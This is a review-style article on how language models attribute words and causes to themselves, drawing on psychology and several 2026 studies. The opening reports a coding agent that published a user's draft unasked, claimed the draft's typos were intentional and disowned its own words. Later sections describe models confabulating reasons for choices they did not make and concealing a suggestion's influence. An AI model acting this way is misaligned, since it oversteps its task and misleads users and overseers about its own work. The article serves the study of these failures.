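# Failures of self-attribution in AI systems and how audits detect them

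## What self-attribution is and how a language model reads a conversation

In January 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found five typos in a user's draft article, wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft. When the user asked about this, the agent answered "that was your message" (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*).

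Self-attribution is a system's judgement about which words and actions came from it and what caused its answers. One branch, authorship attribution, is the judgement of who produced a piece of text or an action. The other, causal attribution, is the judgement of what an answer depended on, for example whether a chatbot gave a certain date because a search result contained it or would have given that date anyway. A system expresses both in self-reports, which are any statements it makes about its own outputs, actions, reasoning or states.

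Researchers do not yet agree on what "self-attribution" means. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for the causal branch, while *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) uses it for a model's apparent authorship of the work it is grading.

A model can misjudge authorship in two ways. It can disown words it wrote, as Claude Code did, or claim words that came from elsewhere. For example, a developer might type a wrong sum into the assistant's side of a chat, and the model might later apologise for the bad arithmetic as its own. In humans, the ability to make these judgements is called source monitoring. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) explains that a system that cannot tell its own output from a user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts that the user supplied.

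Causal attribution requires a definition of "depended on", and Zhou and colleagues define it by removal. They ask a model a question together with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, then ask the same question four more times without that information. The information was influential if the model gave the suggested answer at first and gives it in at most one of the four reruns. It was not influential if the model did not give the suggested answer at first, or still gives it in at least three reruns. Cases with exactly two are left unscored. This definition covers the model's behaviour, not its inner workings. A suggestion counts as non-influential if it only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, or if it prompts the model to correct it.

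A model commits an omission when it switches to the user's suggested answer and then reports that it relied on nothing. It commits a false attribution when it credits the suggestion for an answer it would have reached alone. An omission leads the user to mistake their own suggestion for an independent second opinion, while a false attribution leads them to discount an opinion that was independent.

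### Tokens, roles and the harness

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words that software has converted into numbers. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six integers. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result, repeating these steps many times to produce a reply.

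A conversation is also a single sequence, divided by tokens called role markers that label each stretch of text with a speaker. OpenAI documents one such scheme, the "harmony" format it used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a marker, followed by a header that names one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). Further markers separate the header from the content and close the message. System and developer messages carry settings and instructions, and the assistant is the model. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence with the opening of an assistant message, and the model continues from there.

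The model retains nothing between requests. The software stores the conversation and, as Willison explains, sends all of it to the model again each time the user writes something new. The model's earlier replies therefore return to it as input, and only the label distinguishes them from everyone else's messages.

The software that does this is called the harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. When an agent "runs a command", the model writes a line of text in an agreed form, and the harness detects the line, executes the command and pastes the result into the transcript. In Willison's simplified example, the result appears under the user's label, whereas OpenAI's format gives tools their own role. So a user label does not prove that a person typed the words under it.

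An assistant marker does not prove that the model generated the text it marks. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers may write them themselves. Experimenters routinely do this. Text is on-policy if the model itself generated it in the current interaction, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, a document, a tool or another model. A prefill is off-policy text that someone places in the model's own turn. Anthropic uses the word only for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the input, which the model then continues. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept this kind of prefill, but the interface rejects it for later models. Researchers also use the word for a complete assistant message that the model is then asked to assess. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, for instance,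 the experimenters insert a fixed piece of work as assistant content and then have the user ask the model to rate it.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also generated text, but it is usually hidden from the user or summarised, and it may not be kept for the next turn. OpenAI advises developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, except during a series of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, while older Opus and Sonnet models and every Haiku model through 4.5 lose it. Two models asked "why did you say that?" may therefore differ in whether they still have access to the reasoning they wrote before answering.

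A model's context is everything in front of it at a given moment, which Anthropic compares to working memory. Its weights are the numbers fixed by training. They hold general knowledge and habits of style, and they do not change during a conversation. When a long conversation nears the context limit, some harnesses compact it. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a procedure in which the model writes a summary, the interface drops the earlier messages, and the conversation continues from the summary. The summary is then the model's only evidence of who said what in the dropped messages.

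Finally, a model has activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes each token. It stores versions of these and uses them to process later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A model therefore computes the same activations for a passage, apart from rounding differences, whether it has just generated the passage or someone has pasted it in after the same preceding text. So it can infer authorship only from the labels, the text, and how the text compares with what it would have written.

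### What a model can use to judge authorship

Role markers are the most direct cue. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated their effect by placing each of 150 short neutral texts in an assistant, a user or a system message and asking the model who had written it. Only the label and its formatting differed. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal activations clearly distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Only seven models, all among those 13, also identified the message as their own when asked. To meet this low threshold, a model had to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of that answer was 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

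A message's label appears to influence whether a model claims to have written it. When Li and colleagues gave a user's message a few of the internal values of an assistant message, the models began to claim they had written it, though to widely varying degrees.

The 0.77 result depends heavily on the chat template. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages, and when the researchers left the block out, the model's probability of answering "you" without prior reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The models also hadn't generated any of these texts, so every answer of "you" identified the correct role but was wrong about who produced the words. Li and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that a deployed model's context is its only record of what it wrote. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment measures how well a model reads labels rather than whether it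 knows what it generated.

Wording is another cue to who wrote a passage, and it can outweigh the role label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models represented assistant-style text as the assistant's even when it was inside tool markers.

A subtler clue to authorship is that a model tends to find its own text easy to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few next tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then let each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, although all the models they compared are well behind today's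 best. However, predictability doesn't prove that a model wrote a text, because a model also finds a memorised poem easy to predict.

The activations stored for earlier tokens can also hold something like a plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, then inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its reply. The model could often report afterwards that someone had prefilled its answer. When they replaced the stored activations of the user's question with those from a prompt that asked for haggis outright, the reports of a prefill almost disappeared. They interpret this to mean that the model had chosen a food while processing the question and later compared the reply with that choice. But the replaced activations also carry the question, so the swap may have changed the model's understanding of what the user asked as well as its plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey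 don't settle how models judge authorship in general, but suspect they use a mixture of strategies.

Much of this disappears in a new session, which keeps only the text that the harness passes on. If a user pastes in an essay that the same model wrote yesterday, the essay arrives under the user's label, without the conversation that led to it or the activations from that conversation. The wording is the same, and the model can still predict it easily.

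### Errors, lies and bad records

A false self-report is a lie only if it is intended to deceive, and nothing in Dwyer's account suggests that Claude Code had identified the true author and hidden the fact. Such cases are better described as what psychologists call confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of one's own act or reasons, given without intent to deceive. Showing that a model lied would require further evidence, such as reasoning in which it names the real author just before it answers with someone else's name.

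Checking a self-report takes different evidence from checking an ordinary factual claim. An atlas can settle whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not whether the user said so earlier in the chat, and a model can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Authorship reports have to be checked against a log of who produced what. Causal reports, such as a claim that a suggestion did not affect an answer, also require rerunning the model without the suggestion, because even a complete log does not show what the model would have answered.

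Whether a model has misattributed a message depends on the log it actually received. If a harness puts a user marker in front of the model's own words, then "that was your message" is an accurate reading of a false record, and the fault lies in the software. Dwyer suspected this kind of fault, but in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) he adds that readers had doubted that explanation after seeing similar behaviour in other products. The raw token sequence, including role markers, is usually enough to tell whether the harness or the model made the error, while a screenshot of the chat window is not.

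### Rereading and introspection

Correct self-reports also need careful interpretation, because a model can often produce one by rereading the transcript. Introspection here means that a report draws on the model's own internal states and not merely on text any reader could consult. Ranjan and colleagues had six open models either copy a word the user supplied or make one up, then immediately say where the word came from. All six were right about their own words 100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to direct retrieval, meaning that the models could look up the made-up word because it was still in the context.

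Causal reports allow a similar shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tested a mechanical rule that attributes an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match. The rule uses no model, yet it scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.50. Models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them, so a match with a wrong suggestion is strong evidence of influence. Among answers that match the suggestion, the rule cannot distinguish those it influenced from those the model reached independently, so it performs at chance. Zhou and colleagues trained models that do better on those cases, but they do not claim that the models introspect, since a model may infer what influenced it much as an observer would.

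A fairer test of introspection compares the model with an outside reader who has the same transcript. Such a reader would also score 100% on the made-up words. The reader would have little evidence to use on "Haggis is", because the transcript doesn't show which food the model had been about to choose, though a perceptive reader might guess that few assistants would choose haggis unprompted.

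## How people attribute words, thoughts and choices to themselves

Long before anyone tested language models for introspection, psychologists asked whether people's self-reports contain anything an outside observer could not infer. They studied how people remember which words were theirs, how they sense that a movement is their own, how they explain their behaviour, and how they react when someone misinforms them about a choice they have just made. Researchers now borrow these theories and experimental designs to test language models, although people and models differ in ways that reverse some of the predictions.

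### Remembering whose words they were

People often remember a remark but not who made it. In *Reality Monitoring* (1981), Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that memories typically carry no record of their source, so people infer it later from what a memory contains. Memories of things seen or heard tend to hold more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of things imagined tend to hold more traces of the cognitive operations, or mental work, that produced them. Finke, Johnson and Shyi summarised and tested this explanation in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (1988). Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993) set out a broader framework that also covers eyewitness testimony and unintentional plagiarism.

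The standard experiment is the word-pair task. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave 45 people familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes both words appeared, and sometimes the participant had to imagine the second. After each block of 24 pairs, participants saw the first words again, mixed with new ones, and said whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or not encountered it in the experiment. They recognised 89.8% of the pairs they had completed themselves and 82.8% of the pairs they had only perceived, but they were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

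There are at least two explanations for this tendency. People may need only a little sensory detail to conclude that something came from outside. They may also assume they would remember producing a word themselves, and so credit it to someone else when no such memory comes to mind. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect.

People's tendency to attribute their own words to others depends on what the experimenter asks. Cooper, Plaisted-Grant and colleagues (2016), in *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Adults with Autism Spectrum Conditions*, used a similar task in which either the participant or the experimenter read each pair aloud. The 24 participants without autism correctly identified the speaker for 95% of the pairs the experimenter had read, but only 84% of those they had read themselves. The tendency disappeared when they were asked whether they had seen or imagined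 the second word, with accuracy of 82% for seen words and 84% for imagined ones. Mental effort also helped participants identify the speaker, which they did 94% of the time when someone had to supply the missing word, compared with 84% when both words were on the screen.

Johnson and Raye's model also predicts that people should easily mistake something they imagined effortlessly for something they saw, because the memory lacks the traces of effort that would mark it as their own. Finke and colleagues tested this with drawings of symmetrical shapes. Students rated the missing half of a shape as easier to imagine when the axis of symmetry was vertical (mean difficulty 1.86 on a five-point scale) than when it was horizontal (2.50). Another 96 students then viewed a mixture of whole and half shapes, and 48 of them had to imagine each half shape as complete. These 48 were worse than the control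 group at remembering which shapes they had seen whole when the symmetry was vertical, but not when it was horizontal. The effort of constructing the harder images apparently helped students recognize them as imagined, although Finke and colleagues acknowledge that the easier images may also have been more detailed.

Resemblance between sources has a similar effect. Finke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people more often confused words they had imagined with words another person had spoken if they had imagined them in that person's voice. Confusion is also likely when a memory combines what someone perceived with what they inferred. Someone who hears that a spy threw a secret document into a fireplace may later claim to have heard that the spy burned it.

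People also make the opposite error and claim other people's ideas, which psychologists call cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, in *Cryptomnesia* (1989), had groups of four people take turns naming members of categories such as sports. Each person then tried to recall their own contributions and to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Although told not to repeat others' answers, participants did so in roughly 3% to 9% of their responses, depending on the task. The framework can explain this too. When an idea comes to mind without any detail about where or from whom a person heard it, they can easily mistake it for their own, especially when they are focused on finding ideas rather than checking sources.

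Producing a word gives the speaker some evidence that a listener lacks. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had pairs of students take turns producing words while others listened. The speakers were later more accurate than the listeners at identifying who had produced each word. The AI counterpart of this experiment compares a model with an outside reader of the same transcript.

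The framework predicts that a language model will guess who wrote a text wherever it has no record of the source. Its errors should then depend on resemblance, so that it claims other people's text when it looks like its own and disowns text it wrote that looks different. A model that summarises a conversation should sometimes attribute its own inferences to the user, as listeners did with the burned document.

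### Comparing a movement with its predicted result

Source monitoring explains judgements people make minutes or days after an event, whereas the comparator account concerns the moment of acting. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, known as an efference copy. An internal model of the body uses this copy to predict what the movement will feel like, and the brain compares the prediction with the actual sensation. The movement feels like one's own if the two match and foreign if they don't. Christopher Frith, a neuropsychologist, used this idea in *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of Schizophrenia* (1992) to explain why some patients feel that an outside force controls their movements.

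The best-known evidence is that people can barely tickle themselves. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (1999), Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert had 16 people move a robotic arm with one hand while a second robot stroked their other palm with a piece of foam. When the foam followed the hand exactly, the touch tickled less than when the robot moved by itself. Ratings of ticklishness rose as the experimenters increased the delay between the hand's movement and the foam's from zero to 200 milliseconds, and as they rotated the direction of the stroke up to 90 degrees away from the hand's. Participants caused the touch at every delay and rotation, so the reduction seems to depend on how closely the sensation matches a precise prediction. Blakemore and colleagues reported in 2000 that patients with auditory hallucinations or experiences of outside control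 felt touches they produced about as strongly as touches from the experimenter.

These experiments measured the strength of a sensation and did not ask participants who had caused it. The healthy participants knew they were moving the robot even when a delay made the foam tickle. The results are therefore good evidence that the brain predicts the effects of its own commands, but weaker evidence that people rely on that prediction to decide whether an act was theirs, because people can also use other information, including what they remember intending to do.

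Extending the account from movements to thoughts is more controversial. The extended account holds that people with hallucinations fail to predict or recognise their own inner speech, and so hear it as someone else's voice. Garrison and colleagues note in its favour that it explains the direction of the error, because a thought that arrives without a matching prediction would seem to come from outside. They also report the objection that producing a thought may not have the same physiological consequences as producing a movement. Without a command to copy or a sensation to predict, there would be nothing to compare. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher also objected that people do not normally form an intention to think something before they think it.

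Garrison and colleagues wrote that there was no direct evidence of a comparator for auditory processing. Later the same year, Thomas Whitford and colleagues reported such evidence in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* (2017). They had people silently produce a syllable at the moment a recorded syllable played, and found a smaller early brain response to the recording when the two syllables matched. This suggests that deliberate inner speech generates a prediction of a sound. It is still unknown whether the same holds for thoughts that simply occur to a person, which is the case that matters for hallucinations. *Reality Monitoring and Feedback Control of Speech Production Are Related Through Self-Agency* links the comparator account to source monitoring by relating people's memory for which words they had supplied to how they control their speech using what they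 hear.

The comparator account predicts that a language model will treat text as inserted if it differs from what the model was about to write, and as its own otherwise. Llama's reports of a prefill in the "Haggis is" experiment fit this pattern.

### Explaining behaviour as an observer would

People can know that an act was their own without knowing why they did it. Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that people partly infer their own attitudes and feelings from their behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. To the extent that internal cues are weak or ambiguous, a person is in the same position as an outside observer.

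Bem's main evidence was a reinterpretation of an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959). They had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. When the students were later asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5, the $1 group gave an average rating of 1.35 and the $20 group −0.05. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that the poorly paid students had changed their attitude to relieve the discomfort of having lied for so little. Bem's explanation doesn't require any discomfort. Students who were paid $20 can easily explain their praise by the money, while those who were paid $1 can conclude that the tasks must have been fairly enjoyable. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to estimate a participant's attitude, they also gave the $1 participant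 the higher rating.

This match shows that observers could reach the students' conclusions from the behaviour alone, but the students may have reached them differently. The same limitation applies to the best-known work on causal self-reports, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977).

Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Shoppers explained their choices by describing differences in quality that did not exist, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

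From this and similar studies, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead explain them using shared beliefs about what usually causes what. These explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. Nisbett and Wilson supported this with comparisons in which outsiders who had only heard the situation described named much the same influences as the participants did.

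Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that the tests did not rule out introspective access. They thought Nisbett and Wilson's claim, as stated, was hard to falsify because any accurate report could count as a correct guess from a shared belief. They also objected to the comparisons between groups. An experimenter can see the effect of varying something between two groups by comparing their averages, but each participant experiences only one version and may not know that another exists. A participant who fails to report the difference might still have accurate access to their own mental processes.

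In the stocking study, about a quarter of shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had no effect. Some of those who picked it would therefore probably have chosen the same pair wherever it lay, and they were right to deny that position influenced them. The group result shows that many denials were wrong, but not which ones. The differences in quality that shoppers invented are also hard to explain as accurate introspection. The study is therefore strong evidence that people sometimes confabulate about causes, but much weaker evidence that they lack access to causes in general.

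The observer account predicts that a language model will explain its choices most accurately when the true cause is the one a reader would guess. A model should readily report that a customer's complaint led it to recommend a refund, but rarely report that it chose an option because the option came last in a list. Another model given the same transcript should explain the first model's choices in similar ways and make similar mistakes.

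### Defending a choice one did not make

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson could say that a shopper's explanation might have been true. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues removed much of that doubt in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

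Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting suspicions they voiced afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. When they missed a swap, participants justified choices they had not made, and some of their reasons could not have influenced the original decision. One participant praised the woman's earrings, although the woman in the photograph originally chosen wore none. Independent raters found the reasons people gave after a swap just as specific, emotional and confident as those they gave for real choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

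The rate of detection varies with the material. According to Wu, people notice between a third and a half of swaps when the experimenter reverses their stated moral or political attitudes, which they presumably know better than their opinion of a stranger's face. In another experiment by Wu, 50 people chose the better of two AI-written responses and then had to justify the choice. In 200 cases, the screen showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps. The screen did not show the response they had chosen or an A or B label, so they could check the heading only against their memory.

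People may notice a swap without reporting it. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine of those who described it in a questionnaire afterwards had reported none of their swaps at the time. Some people also accepted the false response but gave reasons that fitted their original one, apparently drawing on their memory of it. Experimenters will therefore overestimate blindness if they count only objections, and overestimate confabulation if they treat every justification as an instance of it.

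Accepting a false choice can have lasting effects. Wu cites studies in which people became more likely to choose the faces they had wrongly defended, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. Bem's theory would predict this, since people who believe they chose something have a reason to think they like it.

The prediction for language models is that a model given a false account of its own choice will often accept the account and produce fluent reasons for the option it did not choose, especially if its original preference was weak.

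### How far the analogy with language models holds

Unlike a person, a model usually has a verbatim transcript with a label on every message. The central premise of source monitoring, that memories carry no source label, is therefore false of a model's context as long as the labels are present and correct. The premise does apply to the weights, because training leaves a model able to reproduce a joke or an argument without any dependable record of where it came from, much like Brown and Murphy's participants when they offered someone else's idea as new. It also applies to text that reaches a new session without its labels or survives only in a summary.

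A model may have a transcript and still use it poorly. When Ranjan and colleagues put a whole list of word pairs between the models' own words and the questions about them, the models no longer scored perfectly, and they identified supplied words more accurately than their own. This resembles people's tendency to attribute words to an external source. Ranjan and colleagues explain the result by the richer perceptual and contextual features of supplied words, but that is hard to accept for models that receive supplied and generated words as the same kind of token. Without feedback, most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, so a general tendency to answer "external" would produce the same pattern.

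A model that processes only text has no sensory detail to examine, but writing style can serve a similar purpose to a speaker's voice. So the prediction that resemblance causes confusion still applies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* provides some support for this prediction, since it found that the wording of a text could outweigh its role label.

The prediction about effort holds up less well, and may even reverse. In people, words that come to mind easily leave few traces of mental work, which makes them easier to mistake for someone else's. If a model uses predictability as a clue to authorship, ease should make text seem more like its own. Ranjan and colleagues found another reversal. Closely related word pairs encourage source errors in people, but in immediate tests they slightly improved the models' copying of supplied words and had at most a negligible effect on source accuracy.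 Written reasoning is a better counterpart to the human traces of effort, since it records some of the work that led to an answer. If so, a model should identify its own contributions more accurately when the harness keeps its earlier reasoning than when it drops it. The framework suggests testing this, although a positive result could also come from the model simply rereading its reasoning.

The comparator account is easier to test in language models in one respect. Critics could doubt that the brain predicts its own thoughts, but researchers can read a model's predictions directly. However, the model has no efference copy. The brain copies the command it actually sent, whereas a model produces only probabilities and the software chooses the token. Comparing the model's predictions with the text therefore measures how surprising the text is. This comparison will wrongly flag the model's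 own output when the software picks an unlikely word, and it will miss inserted text that says what the model would have said anyway. The account can still predict that unexpected text will tend to seem foreign, but experiments on prefills have to separate surprise from authorship.

Self-perception theory needs the fewest changes to apply to models, because it requires neither perception nor a special kind of memory. A model that can read its transcript can explain itself as an observer would. Experiments on models can also address one of Smith and Miller's objections. Nobody could send a shopper back to the same moment with the stockings in a different order, but reruns like those of Zhou and colleagues do the equivalent for a model, so they provide evidence about the individual case as well as a group average. Smith and Miller's other concern remains, since an accurate report may still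 be a good inference from the transcript.

Choice blindness occurs only under certain conditions. The card trick changed the photograph but did not alter the participant's memory. Telling a model that it chose B while the transcript still shows A is equivalent. The model can catch the error by rereading the transcript, and most of the 15 models that Wu tested did so almost every time. Editing the transcript to show B is more drastic because it changes the record that the model would consult. After the software recomputes the activations from the edited text, the model's only remaining evidence of the change is that B may not be what it would have chosen.

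## Remembering what the model itself said earlier in a conversation

A model that still has the transcript of a conversation can look up what it said, yet some models fail to do so even when the answer is only a few messages back. Two experiments from 2026 tested this. In July, Ranjan and colleagues reported how well models remember whether a word came from them or from the user. In March, Wu reported what models do when someone misinforms them about a choice they have just made.

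### Judging a word's source at once

Ranjan and colleagues adapted the word-pair task that psychologists use with people. They tested six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. On half the trials, the user's message contained a complete pair and the model had to copy the second word. On the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to supply its own. The model also rated how closely the two words were related, labeled the second word "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own), and gave its confidence from 1 to 6.

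The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways. The model did everything in a single reply, took the four steps in four successive turns, or completed a whole list of pairs before answering any question about sources.

In the first two arrangements, all six models recognised all of their own words, so every error was a model claiming a word that the user had supplied. Accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4% of them in a single reply and all of them over four turns, while Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% over four turns.

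Many of the errors began with a copying mistake. In the single-reply arrangement, Gemma 3 12B miscopied the supplied word in 63.2% of cases. If the user supplies "bread, butter" and the model writes "bread, toast", for example, "toast" is the model's own word. "Internal" is then arguably the right answer, but the scoring counts it as wrong because the user had supplied a word. Ranjan and colleagues call these mistakes reading hallucinations and acknowledge that the question about the source makes little sense after one. These mistakes were the strongest predictor of a wrong answer about the source.

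Ranjan and colleagues conclude that, copying mistakes aside, models can mostly tell which words came from the user. This seems right for the larger models but not for Gemma 3 12B. Over four turns, it miscopied only 10.4% of the supplied words, but of the 129 it copied correctly, it attributed just 53.5% to the user. Within a single reply, it had correctly attributed all 53 of the words it copied correctly.

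### Judging it after a whole list

In the third arrangement, the model first completed 10 or 20 pairs, half of each kind. The researchers then gave it new instructions, showed it the first word of each pair, one at a time, and asked whether the second word was external or internal. Each model went through 200 such conversations in each of four conditions, with the shorter or longer list and with or without feedback on its answers.

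The average results across the six models appear below. The last two columns follow from the first two by arithmetic.

| | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Balanced accuracy | Share of "external" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 49.9% |

Without feedback, the models were right about supplied words about twice as often as about their own, but much of this gap comes from response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the source. They answered "external" for about 69% of the words, although only half were external. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without remembering anything. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of word, corrects for this bias, and it was 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In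 an extreme case, a version of Gemma 3 27B that Google had trained to tolerate compression misattributed all of its own words in 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, and none in the other 24.

A measure called d' estimates how well a judge separates two sources, apart from any such bias. Without feedback, d' was close to zero for most of the models, which means they could hardly tell the sources apart. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d' of 2.01 on the shorter list and 1.62 on the longer one. An unbiased judge with a d' of 2 would be right about 84% of the time. Because the models differed so much, the average of 57% describes individual models poorly.

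Llama 4's larger total size did not help it. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number in use matters more than the total, but six models from two families are too few to establish this.

The poor results of so many models are surprising because the "delay" only added text between the word and the question, and the earlier messages were meant to stay in the conversation. To answer correctly, a model had to find the user's message containing the test word and check whether a second word or a blank followed it. Role labels were little help because the model had written the second word in its own turn in both cases, whether it copied the word or invented it. The wording of the task may also have confused the models, since it described the test word as belonging to a pair "for which you reported the same word as word_2 or imagined it".

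Copying mistakes do not explain the failure. Without feedback, the models identified 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had miscopied. Leaving out the miscopied words therefore raises the score on supplied words only slightly, and it does not change the models' poor results on their own words.

Another possible explanation is that some models never received the early pairs. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and used its default context length, which they didn't report. Ollama's *Context length* gives defaults of about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory, while a copy of Ollama's *FAQ* gives 2,048. When a conversation exceeds the limit, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a page from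 an online course. The shorter conversations without feedback would probably have fitted into 4,000 tokens, and most models did badly on those too. Truncation is a greater concern for the longer lists with feedback, because the feedback added several sentences to every message.

### What feedback changed

In half the conversations, each new message began with feedback on whether the model's previous answer was correct. During the test, this feedback also included the correct source. Feedback almost closed the gap in accuracy between supplied words and the models' own, but balanced accuracy stayed at about 57%. The share of "external" answers fell from 69% to 50%. On average, feedback corrected the models' bias towards answering "external" but did not change their ability to tell the sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues favour the interpretation that feedback also improved the models' judgements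 about their own words. The averages don't support this, although some individual models changed much more than the averages show.

On the shorter list, feedback raised the d' of Llama 3.3 70B from 2.01 to 2.28 but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B to −0.95. A negative value means that the model was more likely to call a word its own if the user had supplied it. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a systematic inversion of its answers rather than a loss of memory, since a model that had forgotten everything would score around zero.

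However, a model could produce inverted answers without remembering any sources. Each list contained equal numbers of supplied and generated words, so once the model has learned from feedback that several words were internal, most of the remaining ones must be external. A model that always repeated the most frequent label in the feedback so far would be right only about 35% of the time on a list of ten. A model that counted the labels and picked the rarer one would do better than chance for the same reason. The scores with feedback therefore don't measure memory alone.

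Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7, and the effect was stronger with the longer list. Llama 3.3 70B almost never miscopied a word in any condition, which may partly explain why it did so much better than the other models.

### Confidence that no longer tracks accuracy

Asking a model how confident it is about a source could help a user if its confidence were higher when it was right. When the models judged a word immediately, they tended to be more confident in their correct answers and less confident after miscopying a word. Both tendencies disappeared when they judged the words after a whole list. Within a conversation, a model's confidence was on average only 0.001 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, on a six-point scale. Without feedback it was 0.06 points higher for correct answers, and with feedback it was lower by the same amount.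 Confidence depended most on which model was answering.

The overall results for Llama 3.3 70B look even worse. The model was most accurate when it had feedback on the shorter list, but in that condition the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random incorrect one was only 0.34. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information. Ranjan and colleagues point out that this figure combines the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, the model's confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without. The model was apparently more confident about one kind of word and more accurate about the other. A user who doesn't already know the source of a word can't separate the two kinds, so the model's stated confidence would still mislead them.

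### Being told it chose the other response

Wu adapted the choice blindness experiment for language models. He tested 15 models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model saw 200 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, chose the better response in each pair and gave its reasons. The experimenter then named the rejected response as the model's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made it stronger. In a control condition, the experimenter used the same words with the letter of the response the model had chosen.

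Nine of the 15 models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33.0%. In an earlier trial run, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times out of 100 and accepted the false account once. In that case, it had chosen Response B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps, and had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter said it had chosen A, the model praised A as focused and clear and dismissed B as a confusing tangent.

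These rates may overstate how often a model formed a false belief about its choice. The experimenter asked for an argument for Response A, and a model can write one without believing that it chose A. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the replies as accepting the false account, detecting it or ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the classification and agreed in 95.8% of cases, but both judges could tell only whether a model objected, not what it believed.

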